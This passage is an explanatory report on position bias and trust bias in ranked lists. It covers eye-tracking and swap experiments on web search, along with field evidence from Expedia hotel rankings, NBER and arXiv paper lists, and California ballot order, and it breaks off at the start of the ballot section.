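# Position bias and trust bias: why people favour the top results in ranked lists

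## What are position bias and trust bias?

Position bias is the tendency to choose items near the top of a ranked list, such as search results, products or job candidates, more often than their quality alone would warrant. Trust bias is one part of position bias, in which people judge an item to be better because it is ranked highly. Both terms come from research on web search, and researchers now also use them for recommendation systems and hiring platforms.

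On desktop computers, the ten results on the first page of a Google search together took about 95% of all clicks on generic results, according to *Antitrust* (2017), the European Commission's press release on its €2.42 billion fine against Google for favouring its own shopping service. The top result alone took about 35%, and the first result on the second page took about 1%.

Three things could produce such figures. The top result may be the best one, since search engines try to put the best result first. It may be the only one that many people saw. Or people may have read several results and judged the first more favourably because it was first. All three could be true of the same page.

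The Commission had evidence that clicks depended on more than a result's quality. When the top result moved to the third rank, it lost about half of its clicks, even though the page behind the link had not changed. The figure does not show whether the lost clicks belonged to people who no longer saw the result or to people who saw it and thought less of it. The difference matters to anyone who wants to weaken the effect, because a layout that gets people to read further down would help those who do not look at the lower results but do little for those who already read them and discount them.

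### The terms

An item's rank is its place in the list. Rank 1 is the top, so a "high" rank is a low number. Relevance is how well an item serves the user's need, judged without knowledge of its rank. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) asked judges to sort search results by how promising they looked, and shuffled the results first so that Google's order could not sway the judges. Even careful relevance judgments contain some disagreement. When two of these judges each had a clear preference between two results, they preferred the same one in 89.5% of cases.

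Searchers on a results page read snippets, the title and short extract that the search engine shows for each web page. (Older papers call a snippet an abstract.) A good page can have a dull snippet, and Radlinski and Joachims point out in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* that a misleadingly attractive snippet can win more clicks for a worse page.

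Position bias is any effect of an item's rank, apart from its quality, on whether people look at the item or choose it. Trust bias is the part of position bias that remains after examination, which means looking at an item long enough to judge it. A recruiter who never opens the fortieth application in a list shows position bias but not trust bias. If the recruiter reads the first two applications with equal care, finds the same qualifications in both, and prefers the first because the software put it there, that is trust bias.

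The terms date from the mid-2000s, when search researchers wanted to use clicks to train their ranking systems. Expert judgments of relevance are slow and expensive to collect. Clicks cost almost nothing, but they are a biased signal of relevance (Oosterhuis, 2020, *Learning from User Interactions with Rankings*). Joachims and colleagues introduced "trust bias" in 2005, Radlinski and Joachims wrote of "presentation bias" a year later, and Craswell and Taylor used "position-bias" in the title of their 2008 paper, *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*.

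"Position bias" now has two meanings: the whole dependence of clicks on position, and the narrower effect that people are less likely to look at items further down. Many papers on click models, which are formulas that give the probability of a click from an item's rank and relevance, use the narrow meaning. *Unifying Online and Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2020), for example, treats trust bias as separate from position bias. It also adds "item-selection bias" for items so far down that nobody sees them. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the narrow meaning as the original one. That is debatable, since Craswell and Taylor used the term in the broad sense and treated fading attention as one possible cause among several.

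Hiring researchers mostly use "position bias" to mean the whole effect of a candidate's place in a list. Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri (2023), in *The Initial Screening Order Problem*, define it as the penalty or premium that candidates receive from their place in the order. Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, studied shortlisting, in which recruiters choose a few candidates for interview or closer assessment. They measured position bias by the ranks from which people picked candidates, whatever their reasons. Researchers who study recommendation systems also use this broad meaning, for example in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026).

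From here on, this report uses "position bias" in the wide sense and "less examination" for the narrow one. The two meanings can mislead someone who reads both literatures. A click-model paper that corrects its data for position bias may have corrected only for people not looking, leaving trust bias in the data. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) presents a method that it proves to be the first unbiased way of correcting clicks for both.

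### Why click shares prove little

A good ranking system puts good items first, so the top result's share of clicks reflects both its position and its quality. Statisticians call this confounding. *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?* describes an experiment with students in Dublin in which a group of fourteen ranked shuffled search results. Their average ranking closely matched Google's (r² = 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match). Someone who clicks the top result of such a list may therefore be choosing it only for its quality.

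A measure that seems to reflect only rank can also be confounded. Fabris and colleagues calculated how often people shortlisted candidates from the bottom half of a list, and took a figure further below 50% as a sign of stronger position bias. But their lists ran from fitter to less fit candidates, either overall or within each ethnic group, so people who ignored rank and chose on merit would also have scored below 50%.

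Raw clicks can also make a bad item look good. Radlinski and Joachims ran a search engine for a large archive of academic papers and saw that users clicked the fifth result for only about 5% of queries. When they moved the fiftieth result to first or second place, users clicked it more than 5% of the time. Someone looking only at clicks would have to conclude that the fiftieth result was more relevant than the fifth.

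To separate the effect of rank from that of quality, researchers can run a swap experiment, in which they show the same items in different orders. In a hypothetical example, two web pages, A and B, explain how to get red wine out of a carpet. A thousand searchers see A above B, and another thousand, drawn at random from the same group, see B above A. Each searcher clicks at most one result.

| Order shown | Clicks on A | Clicks on B | No click |
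|---|---|---|---|
| A above B | 600 | 200 | 200 |
| B above A | 300 | 400 | 300 |

The two rows together let us compare the pages at the same rank. In the top place A gets 600 clicks and B gets 400, and in the lower place A gets 300 and B gets 200. A draws one and a half times as many clicks in both places, and since rank is equal, that advantage belongs to A itself, or at least to its snippet. Moving from the top place to the lower one halves each page's clicks, from 600 to 300 for A and from 400 to 200 for B, which is position bias. In the first row, A's own advantage and its higher place combine to give it three times as many clicks as B (1.5 × 2 = 3), so someone who saw only that row would think A was three times as good.

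Real results are rarely this tidy. The random split matters as much as the swap. If the first thousand people had searched on desktops and the second thousand on phones, the type of screen, rather than the swap, could have caused the difference between the rows.

Radlinski and Joachims applied the idea in FairPairs, a method that a working search engine can use without spoiling its results. For each query, the software divides the list into neighbouring pairs, starting at random from either the first or the second result. It then swaps the results in each pair with a probability of one half, so no result moves more than one place. The researchers count only clicks on the lower result of a pair. They compare how often people click A when B is directly above it with how often they click B when A is directly above it. The clicked result has the same disadvantage of being lower in both cases,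 so the larger count suggests which result is more relevant. In the carpet example, A gets 300 of these clicks and B gets 200, which suggests that A is more relevant.

Their proof that this works needs two assumptions. The first is that clicks depend on how relevant the results are, not on which pages they are. This fails if people skip pages they already know. The second is that making a result more relevant raises its chance of a click more than making the result above it more relevant would.

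### Did people not look, or did they think less of it?

A swap experiment separates the effect of rank from that of quality, but it does not explain why rank matters. In the carpet example, the lower place halved a result's clicks. This could happen without any trust bias if everyone read the top result, only half the searchers read the lower one, and those who read it judged it as they would have at the top. The table would also be the same if everyone read both results but thought less of a result when it was lower, and so clicked it half as often. In that case, all of the position bias would be trust bias.

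"Trust bias" is an awkward name for a pattern found only in click counts, because it names a cause and several causes can produce the same clicks. *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?* proposes one alternative, which psychologists call satisficing: people take the first result that seems good enough instead of looking for the best, which doesn't require trust in the search engine. The article also cites O'Brien and Keane's *Modeling Result-List Searching in the World Wide Web* (2006), which found the same preference for top results in simple text lists. That finding makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to Google's reputation, but it does not rule out trust, because people may expect any list to run from best to worst.

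Even when a screener reads every candidate in full, a difference in judgment between ranks need not come from trust. Alvarez and colleagues model a human screener whose assessments get worse as they tire. Such a screener could score the same candidate differently at rank 5 and at rank 80 without considering who made the list or how.

To tell these causes apart, researchers need to know what people looked at before they chose, which an eye tracker can partly show. Joachims and colleagues used one that films the eye and works out the direction of gaze from the centre of the pupil and the reflection of light on the cornea. It mostly records fixations and saccades. A fixation is a pause on one spot, typically for 200 to 300 milliseconds. People take in most of what they see during these pauses. A saccade is the jump from one fixation to the next, and lasts 40 to 50 milliseconds, which is too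 short to read anything. Researchers count a snippet as examined if the tracker records a fixation on it. In data of this kind, the first two Google results got nearly equal looks but very unequal clicks, which led Joachims and colleagues to ask whether people trusted the order.

Eye tracking has limits. The tracker misses some looks. When people clicked the top result, it had recorded an earlier look at that result in only 90.6% of cases, though they almost certainly saw the link before clicking it. Samples also tend to be small and unrepresentative, as *You are how (and where) you search?* notes; three of the search studies it describes had 36, 22 and 18 participants. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of eye-tracking research, also warns that looking at something does not establish that a person understood, trusted or preferred it.

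Researchers can also ask people how much they trust each result and check whether the answers follow rank. For a long time, few seem to have done so. *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results*, which did ask, notes that earlier researchers had assumed, without testing it directly, that people trust high-ranked results more.

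## What do people look at and click when results are reordered?

The Cornell study that introduced the term "trust bias" combined eye tracking with a swap experiment. Joachims and colleagues asked undergraduates to answer ten questions using Google. Five were navigational tasks, which involve finding a particular page, such as the homepage of the statistician Michael Jordan. The other five were informational tasks, which involve finding a fact, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. The students typed their own queries. They knew the study was about web search, but not that the researchers were interested in the results page.

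In the first phase, 34 students saw Google's results in their usual order, and the eye tracker produced usable data for 29 of them. The second phase had 22 students, with usable data for 16. Software changed each results page before it reached the student's screen. Six of the 16 saw the normal order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole page, usually ten results, in reverse. When the researchers asked afterwards, none of the students said they had suspected anything.

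### Where the students looked

In the first phase, students usually looked at the top two results within their first three fixations and took much longer to reach the third result. They paid less attention to lower results, with a sharp drop around rank 6 or 7. Only five or six results fitted above the page fold, the bottom edge of what is visible without scrolling. Once students had scrolled past the fold, rank made less difference to what they looked at, so some of the apparent effect of rank is due to screen size.

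Students did not always compare the top two results before clicking, so their nearly equal looks at the two are weaker evidence of trust bias than they first seemed. When students clicked the top result, the tracker had recorded an earlier look at the second in only 56.8% of cases. In many of the other cases, they probably chose the top result without reading the second, which would reflect less examination of the second result rather than trust bias.

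Measurement error could also make attention to the two results look more equal than it was. Granka, Feusner and Lorigo write in *Eyetracking in Online Search* that many eye trackers can be off by up to one degree of visual angle, which was 32 to 53 pixels on a typical monitor of the time. A line of text was about 10 pixels high, so a tracker could record a look at the last line of the top snippet as a look at the second snippet.

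### What happened when the top two changed places

In the second phase, judges again compared the snippets so the researchers could check whether students clicked the better of the top two results as often when it ranked second as when it ranked first. The table counts the pages on which a student clicked exactly one of the two.

| Order shown | Better snippet, according to the judges | Clicked only rank 1 | Clicked only rank 2 |
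|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Rank 1 | 19 | 1 |
| Normal | Rank 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Normal | Neither | 9 | 1 |
| Swapped | Rank 1 | 15 | 1 |
| Swapped | Rank 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Swapped | Neither | 11 | 3 |

In the normal order, the better result got 19 of 20 clicks when it was ranked first but 2 of 7 when it was ranked second. If rank had made no difference, its share of clicks would have been about the same in both positions.

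Part of this gap may arise because the better result is much better when Google puts it first, but only slightly better when Google puts it second. The swapped lists help to rule this out, because a better result in second place was then often one that Google had put first. The better result still did worse in second place, with 7 of 17 clicks against 15 of 16 in first place. Users also favoured the top result when the judges saw no difference between the snippets, giving it 20 of the 24 clicks in the two groups.

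These numbers are so small that one more click on the better result would have turned 2 in 7 into 3 in 8. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, reanalysed the data and reported p = 0.003 for both the normal and the swapped comparison, meaning chance alone would rarely produce such differences. But the test they used treats every click as independent, and eleven students made all of these clicks. A student who habitually clicked the top result could have contributed several of the 19. The experiment is decent evidence that rank mattered, but gives only a rough idea of how much.

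The click count is weaker evidence of trust than of the influence of position. Nothing in the published method limits the count to pages where the student had looked at both snippets, so some students who clicked a worse top result may never have read the better one below it. In 2005 the researchers concluded that users had "substantial trust" in the search engine. Two years later they concluded only that position influenced clicks and offered trust as a conjecture, which fits the data better.

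### Reversed lists and "quality bias"

Students who saw reversed lists looked further down the page and clicked lower results, at an average rank of 4.03 compared with 2.66 in the normal order. They also clicked less often, 0.64 times per query instead of 0.80. So they noticed, at least to some extent, that the top results were poor. But if they had followed the same results to their new places in a list of ten, the average rank would have been about 8.3 (11 − 2.66). The actual average moved only about a quarter of the way from 2.66 to 8.3.

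Joachims and colleagues also reported a "quality bias", meaning that clicks depend on the quality of the other results on the page as well as that of the clicked result. Students clicked on worse results when the list was worse. Among clicks on the top five places, the clicked snippets had an average relevance rank of 2.67 in the normal and swapped lists and 3.27 in the reversed lists, where 1 is the snippet that the judges thought best. The 2007 analysis compared only the normal and reversed groups and found a smaller gap, 2.10 against 2.45 (p = 0.02).

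When a page of results is reversed, it is hard to tell whether people click worse results because they have lowered their standards or because of ordinary position bias. The page has the same ten results, but the worst are now at the top, so people who favour the top will click worse results even if their standards have not changed. A cleaner test would keep one result at a fixed rank and vary the quality of the results around it.

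Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (2007), in *In Google we trust*, looked at the same three conditions and also found that students favoured higher links even when the snippets were less relevant. The paper almost certainly describes the same students, so the two papers should count as one body of evidence. They share five authors, and when the group surveyed its own work in *Eye tracking and online search* (Lorigo, Haridasan and colleagues, 2008), it counted only two earlier eye-tracking studies, which matches the two phases at Cornell. Pan and colleagues add that students examined the poorer lists more closely but still succeeded less often.

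### Moving the best result down the page

In *An Eye Tracking Study of the Effect of Target Rank*, Guan and Cutrell moved the best result for each task, the "target", to rank 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 or 8. They tested 22 people aged 18 to 50 with Microsoft's MSN Search and had usable data for 18. Each person did twelve tasks, starting from a query the researchers had written, and saw the target once at each rank for each type of task. Every percentage they reported is therefore a share of 18 people, and the table gives the number of people.

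| Rank of target | Navigational: looked at it | Navigational: clicked it | Informational: looked at it | Informational: clicked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 14 | 17 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 15 | 17 | 6 |
| 4 | 13 | 7 | 16 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| 7 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 8 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Much of the fall in clicks came from people not looking at the target. In informational tasks, only 4 of 18 people looked at it when it was at rank 8. But not looking explains very little of the fall at ranks 2 and 4. When the target was at rank 2, 17 people looked at it, the same number as at rank 1, but the number who clicked it fell from 16 to 6. At rank 4, 16 people looked at it and 3 clicked.

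People looked at the target for less time when it was ranked lower. But that time fell at the same rate in both types of task, so it does not explain why clicks fell so much faster in informational ones. Guan and Cutrell suspected that people had more confidence in the search engine's ranking when they were looking for a fact. In a navigational task, a snippet often makes it obvious that the link leads to the right website. When it is unclear from the snippet whether a link leads to the right fact, rank can influence the choice more.

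This comes closer to showing trust bias than the Cornell data do, because it compares clicks on a result with looks at that same result, but it isn't proof. The other nine results were real ones for the same query, and some may have seemed promising. When the target was at rank 4 or below, people clicked the top result 46% of the time. Some of them may have opened it first because it seemed worth a try, without thinking the target was worse.

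*Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?* describes an experiment in Dublin that tracked clicks but not eye movements. Thirty science students used an imitation of Google to answer 16 computer science questions. Some lists of results appeared in Google's normal order and others in reverse. Google's top-ranked result got 70% of first clicks when it was at the top of the list and 10% when it was at the bottom. The tenth-ranked result got 41% at the top and 2% at the bottom.

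Rank clearly mattered a great deal, since the top place got 41% of first clicks even when it held the worst of the ten results. Quality also mattered, as the top place's share rose to 70% when it held the best result, and the bottom place's share rose from 2% with the worst result to 10% with the best. Some students evidently read to the end of a bad list. Without an eye tracker, the researchers could not tell how many of the others had seen the best result at the bottom and passed it over.

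### When only one result is right

Abualsaud and Smucker (2019), in *Patterns of Search Result Examination*, studied how people search when only one result is plausible. University students typed their own queries to answer twelve simple factual questions, such as how many chapters are in Sun Tzu's *The Art of War*. For ten of the questions, the first results page contained one relevant result, placed at a different rank each time, and nine obviously irrelevant ones. The relevant result's snippet did not contain the answer, so people had to click to get it. The researchers had usable data from 24 people on desktop computers and 11 on phones.

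On desktops, people clicked the relevant result 79% of the time when it was at the top and 21% of the time when it was last. Nearly all of this drop came from people not looking at the result. When they had looked at it for at least a second, they clicked it in 106 of 120 cases (88%), and were about as likely to click it at the bottom of the page as at the top. When they had looked at it for less than a fifth of a second or not at all, they usually typed a new query.

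The one-second cut-off makes the finding look a little stronger than it is, because people who mean to click a search result have a reason to keep looking at it. If we count every look of at least a fifth of a second, people clicked in 132 of 165 cases, or 80%. That is still far more than the three in sixteen who clicked in Guan and Cutrell's informational tasks when the target was at rank 4.

Abualsaud and Smucker do not take this as evidence against trust bias. They point out that the Cornell pages could contain several relevant results, whereas theirs had only one. If the other nine results are about the wrong book, a high rank won't make them seem relevant. The two findings are compatible if rank influences people's judgement mainly when they are choosing between results that could each be good enough.

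The effect of the page fold appeared again on desktop computers, where the screen showed seven results. When the relevant result was at rank 7, people gave up and typed a new query 25% of the time. At rank 8, just below the fold, they did so 54% of the time. The phone screen showed only three results, but people were often willing to scroll as far as the fifth. They typed a new query 27% of the time when the relevant result was at rank 5 and 70% of the time when it was at rank 6. Eleven people used phones, so each phone percentage is based on ten or eleven searches.

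People also differed in how far they read. Abualsaud and Smucker divided the desktop users into 13 "economic" users, who looked at few results and decided quickly, and 11 "exhaustive" users, who looked at more. Economic users rarely scrolled past the first screen of results. The dividing line is somewhat arbitrary, since behaviour varied widely and there was no clear gap between the two groups.

People also generally gave up sooner after a vague query, which suggests that they blamed the query for the bad results. One person who wanted to know when Louis Sachar's novel *Holes* came out typed only "holes novel", looked at three results and then added the author's name. Experiments with ready-made queries cannot capture this behaviour.

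### A German replication

In Hamburg in April 2016, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the design of Pan and colleagues for *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*. They used new tasks suited to German students and had complete data from 25 people, again divided between normal, swapped and reversed lists. After each task, the students rated how relevant each snippet and page was.

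Where students looked depended on position, much as it had at Cornell. The top two places got about as many fixations in the reversed lists, where they held Google's two lowest-ranked results, as in the normal lists. Students also worked harder when the order was reversed, spending an average of 37.6 seconds on a results page, compared with 16.5 seconds on a normal one.

Clicks followed relevance much more closely than fixations did. Google's best result got about 80% of first clicks at rank 1. At rank 2 in the swapped lists it got about 55%, still the most of any result on the page, and at the bottom of the reversed lists it got about 50%. In a statistical model of clicks, relevance had a much larger F value than position (33.7 against 8.3), so it accounted for more of the differences in clicking. In the model of fixations, position had the larger F value (7.5 against 3.6).

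Position still had a statistically significant effect on clicks. Clicks on the best result fell by about 25 percentage points when it moved down one place, although the top two snippets in the swapped lists got nearly equal numbers of fixations. Trust bias would produce such a drop, but chance could too with so few people in each group.

The 50% at rank 10 is surprising because in the other experiments, the best result lost most of its clicks when it was near the bottom.

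| Experiment | People | Who wrote the query | Best result clicked at rank 1 | Best result clicked near the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?* | 30 | Participants | 70% | 10% (rank 10) |
| Guan and Cutrell, navigational | 18 | Researchers | 78% | 22% (rank 8) |
| Guan and Cutrell, informational | 18 | Researchers | 89% | 0% (rank 8) |
| Schultheiß and colleagues | 25 | Researchers | about 80% | about 50% (rank 10) |
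| Abualsaud and Smucker, desktop | 24 | Participants | 79% | 21% (rank 10) |
| Abualsaud and Smucker, phone | 11 | Participants | 91% | 18% (rank 10) |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the Dublin and Hamburg figures are shares of first clicks, while the others are shares of searches in which people clicked the best result.

### Why the German result might differ

Schultheiß and colleagues suggest that people may have become better at searching in the ten years between the studies. The later experiment by Abualsaud and Smucker gives this little support, since their desktop users clicked the relevant result only 21% of the time when it was last. Schultheiß and Lewandowski (2021) also note in *Misplaced trust?* that numerous studies have found that people trust search engines highly, especially Google, but have limited knowledge of them.

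The makeup of the sample is a more plausible explanation. Most of the Hamburg students were studying library and information management or a related subject, and the researchers assume that courses on web searching affected how they chose results. The experiment had no comparison group of students from other fields, so it could not test this assumption.

The fixed queries may have mattered even more. The Hamburg students saw ready-made results pages and could not type a new query, so those who found nothing useful near the top had to read on or click something doubtful. This would explain both the long time spent on reversed pages and the many clicks at the bottom. At Cornell and in Dublin, and in the later study by Abualsaud and Smucker, people who disliked the first few results could search again. On desktops, Abualsaud and Smucker saw people do this 75% of the time when the relevant result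 was at rank 10. Guan and Cutrell supplied the queries, as in Hamburg, but their participants could replace them.

The relevance ratings are also a problem. At Cornell, outside judges rated the snippets, but in Hamburg the students rated them after finishing the task, when they had already clicked on some results and often knew which page held the answer. Schultheiß and colleagues consider this an advantage because each student is the best judge of what they found relevant. But students may have rated some results highly because they had clicked them, which would make clicks appear to follow relevance more closely than they did.

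Small samples could also explain some of the difference. Only about eight students saw each order in Hamburg, and five or six at Cornell. Because the click shares do not depend on the ratings, the Hamburg study is reasonable evidence that people can find and choose a good result at the bottom of a page when they have to keep reading, but weak evidence that they trust Google less than they used to.

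### Phones and mixed results pages

Later work on phones has looked mainly at when people give up. In *Users, Queries, and Bad Abandonment in Web Search*, Abualsaud (2021) gave phone users pages with different kinds of irrelevant results. People gave up fastest when all the results were about the same wrong topic, and were more likely to ask for more when the results covered several subtopics related to the question. So the quality of the visible results affects how far people look, even when none of them is right. Neither this study nor the earlier one on phones swapped two good results, so we cannot tell from them whether phone users show trust bias.

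Most of these experiments also used plain lists of ten links, and the ones in Ithaca and Hamburg removed the advertisements. Marketing researchers in the mid-2000s found a "golden triangle" of intense viewing in the top left corner of pages like these, because people habitually started at the top and read less of each result further down. Out of My Gord's *Just in Time for Christmas* (2019), by one of those researchers, explains that people could scan every results page the same way because the format never changed.

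Search engines have since added pictures, news, videos and, more recently, AI-written answers. According to the same article, a 2014 study of such mixed pages found that people's eyes jumped between the different elements, which the researchers called a "pinball pattern". *Individual Differences In Gaze Patterns For Web Search*, by Dumais, Buscher and Cutrell, tracked attention across the whole page, including advertisements and related searches, and found groups of people with distinct viewing patterns. On a mixed page, the first ordinary link may be well below the top of the screen, and a picture or box further down may draw the eye first.

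## How much does rank matter in real markets, reading lists and elections?

The eye-tracking experiments involved a few dozen people each, and participants had little at stake in what they clicked. Field data can show whether rank still matters when people spend their own money or vote. Few websites show their lists in random order, so researchers have looked for cases where a company shuffled the order for its own purposes or where chance decided it. These studies have large samples but no eye trackers, so they are better at measuring the effect of rank than at explaining it.

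### Hotels in random order

In 2013 the travel agent Expedia released records of hotel searches for a competition to improve its ranking algorithm. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) analysed 166,036 of these searches, made between November 2012 and June 2013. Expedia had listed the hotels in random order in about a third of them. A typical list had 27 hotels, each with its price, star rating and review score. Clicking on a hotel opened a page with more pictures and reviews, where the customer could book.

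Customers clicked on hotels near the top far more often, even though the order was random. On average, a hotel in these lists got a click about 4.4% of the time. Hotels in the top five had a click rate 6.2 percentage points higher than similar hotels at rank 21 or below. The advantage was 2.7 points at ranks 6 to 10 and 0.8 points at ranks 16 to 20.

Once a customer had clicked on a hotel, its rank made no detectable difference to whether they booked it. About 7% of clicks in the random lists led to a booking. That rate was 0.01 percentage points higher for the top five hotels than for those at rank 21 or below, with a margin of error of about 0.55 points. The true difference could therefore be up to about a twelfth of the average booking rate, but is probably no larger.

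When Expedia used its normal ranking, customers who clicked on a hotel were more likely to book it if it was near the top, presumably because the algorithm had put better hotels there.

Ursu's result still allows rank to affect purchases, because hotels near the top get more clicks and therefore more bookings. *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (Greminger, 2022, last revised March 2026) used the same random lists to estimate what happens when a hotel moves from the middle of a 26-hotel list to the top. Its click rate rises by 1.8 percentage points, about 40% of the average, and its booking rate by 0.10 points, about 38% of the average. The two percentages are nearly equal, as we would expect if the extra clicks are as likely as any others to end in a booking.

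Greminger assumes that moving up one place has the same effect anywhere in the list, which understates the effect near the top. In Ursu's figures, the click rate for the top five hotels was 4.8 percentage points higher than for those at ranks 11 to 15.

Some hotels gain more than others from a higher rank. Moving up one place adds 0.19 percentage points to the click rate of a hotel at the 10th percentile of prices, but less than 0.07 points to that of an otherwise identical hotel at the 90th percentile. Hotels that attract more clicks wherever they appear also tend to gain more. Some of this may be because a higher rank multiplies a hotel's clicks, as in the carpet example, where doubling both pages' clicks added more to the popular page.

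Ursu also estimated the effect of rank in dollars, using a model in which customers weigh the effort of looking at another hotel against what they might gain. Customers behaved as if each place further down the list cost them $2.64, when the average room cost about $160 a night. The journal version of *The Power of Rankings*, published in 2018, gives $1.92, so the estimate depends on how the analysis is set up. Both figures are far below the highest earlier estimate, $35, which came from data without random ordering.

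### Could trust explain the clicks on hotels?

The booking result does not rule out trust bias. Customers chose which hotels to click using only what they saw in the list, and they may have expected Expedia to put the best ones first. If so, trust could have influenced their clicks but stopped mattering once they saw a hotel's own page.

Ursu tested this using "opaque offers", which are advertisements for a discounted room in an unnamed hotel. When Expedia showed one in fifth place, the fifth hotel moved down to sixth place on the page. Expedia still ranked that hotel fifth, so customers had no new reason to think it was worse, but its click rate fell by about two percentage points. Ursu concluded that people click less on lower hotels because looking further takes effort, not because they expect those hotels to be worse.

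This evidence is fairly weak. The drop was barely statistically significant. In the largest destination, where Ursu could control for differences between individual hotels, the margin of error was more than five times the estimate. Some customers may also have clicked on the advertisement instead of the hotel, which the records do not show. And customers who judge hotels by their place on the page might not work out which items Expedia had ranked.

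The comparison of bookings after a click also has a weakness, because Expedia randomised the order of the hotels but customers chose which ones to click. Someone who scrolls down to the 25th hotel may be keener to book than someone who clicks the first, or may click only because that hotel looks unusually good. Either would raise the booking rate after a click for low-ranked hotels and could mask a small benefit of being near the top. Expedia also released only searches with at least one click, so the data omit everyone who looked at the list without clicking.

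### Advertisers that nearly tied

Search engines auction advertising positions, so the top advertiser may be there because it had a better advertisement or more to gain. An advertiser cannot isolate the effect of position by randomising its own bids, because its position also depends on what its competitors bid.

Narayanan and Kalyanam (2015), in *Position Effects in Search Advertising and their Moderators*, compared advertisements that had almost the same score in the auction, where a tiny difference decides which one goes higher. Two such advertisements should be alike in most other ways, so a clear difference in their clicks or sales probably comes from their positions. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

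The method needs the scores of competing advertisers, which companies normally keep from each other. According to Stanford GSB, the business school where Narayanan works, a nationwide chain had bought three of its competitors but let them advertise separately for a while. The researchers could therefore see the bids, positions, clicks and sales of all four companies, and Google's quality scores for their advertisements.

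Greminger cites this study among those that found larger position effects for smaller or less prominent advertisers. This seems to be the opposite of the hotel result, where more attractive hotels gained more. The reason may be that people who already have a well-known company in mind look for its name wherever it appears, whereas a small company depends on people noticing it. Near-ties only show what happens when an advertisement narrowly wins a place, and a much weaker one might gain less from the same place.

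### New research papers

Expedia's customers had good reason to think that the list ran from best to worst, but subscribers to the weekly email from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, had much less. The email lists new working papers by number, and a paper's number depended on when staff finished checking things such as whether its authors had disclosed their funding.

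In *It's Good to Be First*, Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017) studied 2,110 papers listed in the 2013 and 2014 emails, which went to more than 23,000 subscribers. They found no link between a paper's place in the list and signs of quality, such as having a highly cited author. The employee who compiled the list told them that no author had ever asked about the order or requested a particular place.

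The paper listed first got about 39% more views, 34% more downloads and 31% more citations than other papers in the same week. The reported figures of 33%, 30% and 27% are slightly too low because they are unconverted coefficients from an analysis of logarithms. The citation estimate covers papers from 2012 and 2013 and is very uncertain. The effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to about 70%.

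Much of the advantage went to the first paper alone. The second paper got about 9% more views than papers further down, a difference that could be due to chance. Views then fell by about 1% with each place. The first paper also got about 28% more views from readers with university email addresses, who presumably knew the subject better than most.

As with the hotels, a high place in the NBER list brought a paper more visitors without making each visitor noticeably more interested. First place raised views and downloads by similar percentages, so about the same share of visitors downloaded the first paper as downloaded any other.

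About half of the subscribers received only papers on topics they had chosen, so a paper could be first in their email but tenth in the full list. This probably makes the measured effect smaller than the true one. In September 2015, after seeing the findings, the NBER started to randomise the order.

arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before journals publish them, also sends out lists of new work. Haque and Ginsparg (2009), in *Positional Effects on Citation and Readership in arXiv*, studied the daily lists for astrophysics and two branches of particle physics from 2002 to 2004. The lists ran in order of submission and included full abstracts, so only the first two papers fitted on a normal screen.

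Many authors wanted to be first, and papers submitted just after the 4 p.m. deadline went to the top of the next day's list. Astrophysicists submitted five times as many papers in the ten minutes after the deadline as in any ten-minute period outside the half hour after it. Those who rushed also tended to have better papers. Their papers had a median of 20 citations, compared with 9 for astrophysics papers submitted more than half an hour after the deadline.

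To separate the effect of position from that of quality, Haque and Ginsparg looked at papers that reached the top by accident. These papers arrived well after the rush, on days when few or no authors had submitted early or when staff had removed a paper from above them. The table shows how much higher their medians were than those of papers further down.

| Field | Early downloads | Citations by 2008 |
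|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 53% higher | 44% higher |
| Particle physics, theory | 44% higher | 38% higher |
| Particle physics, phenomenology | 46% higher | 71% higher |

The 71% difference corresponds to a median of 12 citations instead of 7. Haque and Ginsparg suggest that one day at the top of a list could matter years later because extra readers produce a few early citations, which then lead to more. The higher downloads fit this explanation, but the data do not show the later steps.

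### Is there anything to trust in these lists?

Nobody ranked the papers in either list by merit, so trust in a ranker should explain little of the advantage of being first. This argument is weaker for arXiv than for the NBER. Ambitious authors rushed to be first on arXiv, so the top papers were better on average, and regular readers could have noticed. A reader who learned to expect good papers at the top would also have favoured papers that were there by accident. The NBER's order had no such link with quality, though some subscribers may still have assumed it did.

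The last paper in the NBER email got about 10% more views and 17% more downloads than other papers. In *Last but not Least*, Haque and Ginsparg (2010) found that papers near the end of the particle physics lists also had more readers and citations than those in the middle. If people simply believed that lists ran from best to worst, the last paper should have done worst.

Part of the arXiv result arose because just under a fifth of the particle physicists who read the lists on the website used a page that showed each day's papers in reverse order, so they saw the last paper first. Haque and Ginsparg also suggest that readers skim the middle of a list and pay more attention again when they see that the end is near. The middle of the list contained more papers from Asia, which received about 30% fewer citations, but they concluded that geography was not responsible for the result.

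### Names on a ballot

Voters choose directly from the ballot, with no click between seeing a name and making the final choice. California also orders the names by lottery, which makes its elections a good test of how rank affects votes.

Officials in California draw the letters of the alphabet in random order and use that order to list the candidates in the first of the state's 80 assembly districts. In each following district, the top name moves to the bottom and the others move up one place, so in a race with five candidates, each is first in 16 districts. Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, used this system to study 473 candidates in 80 statewide races between 1978 and 2002.

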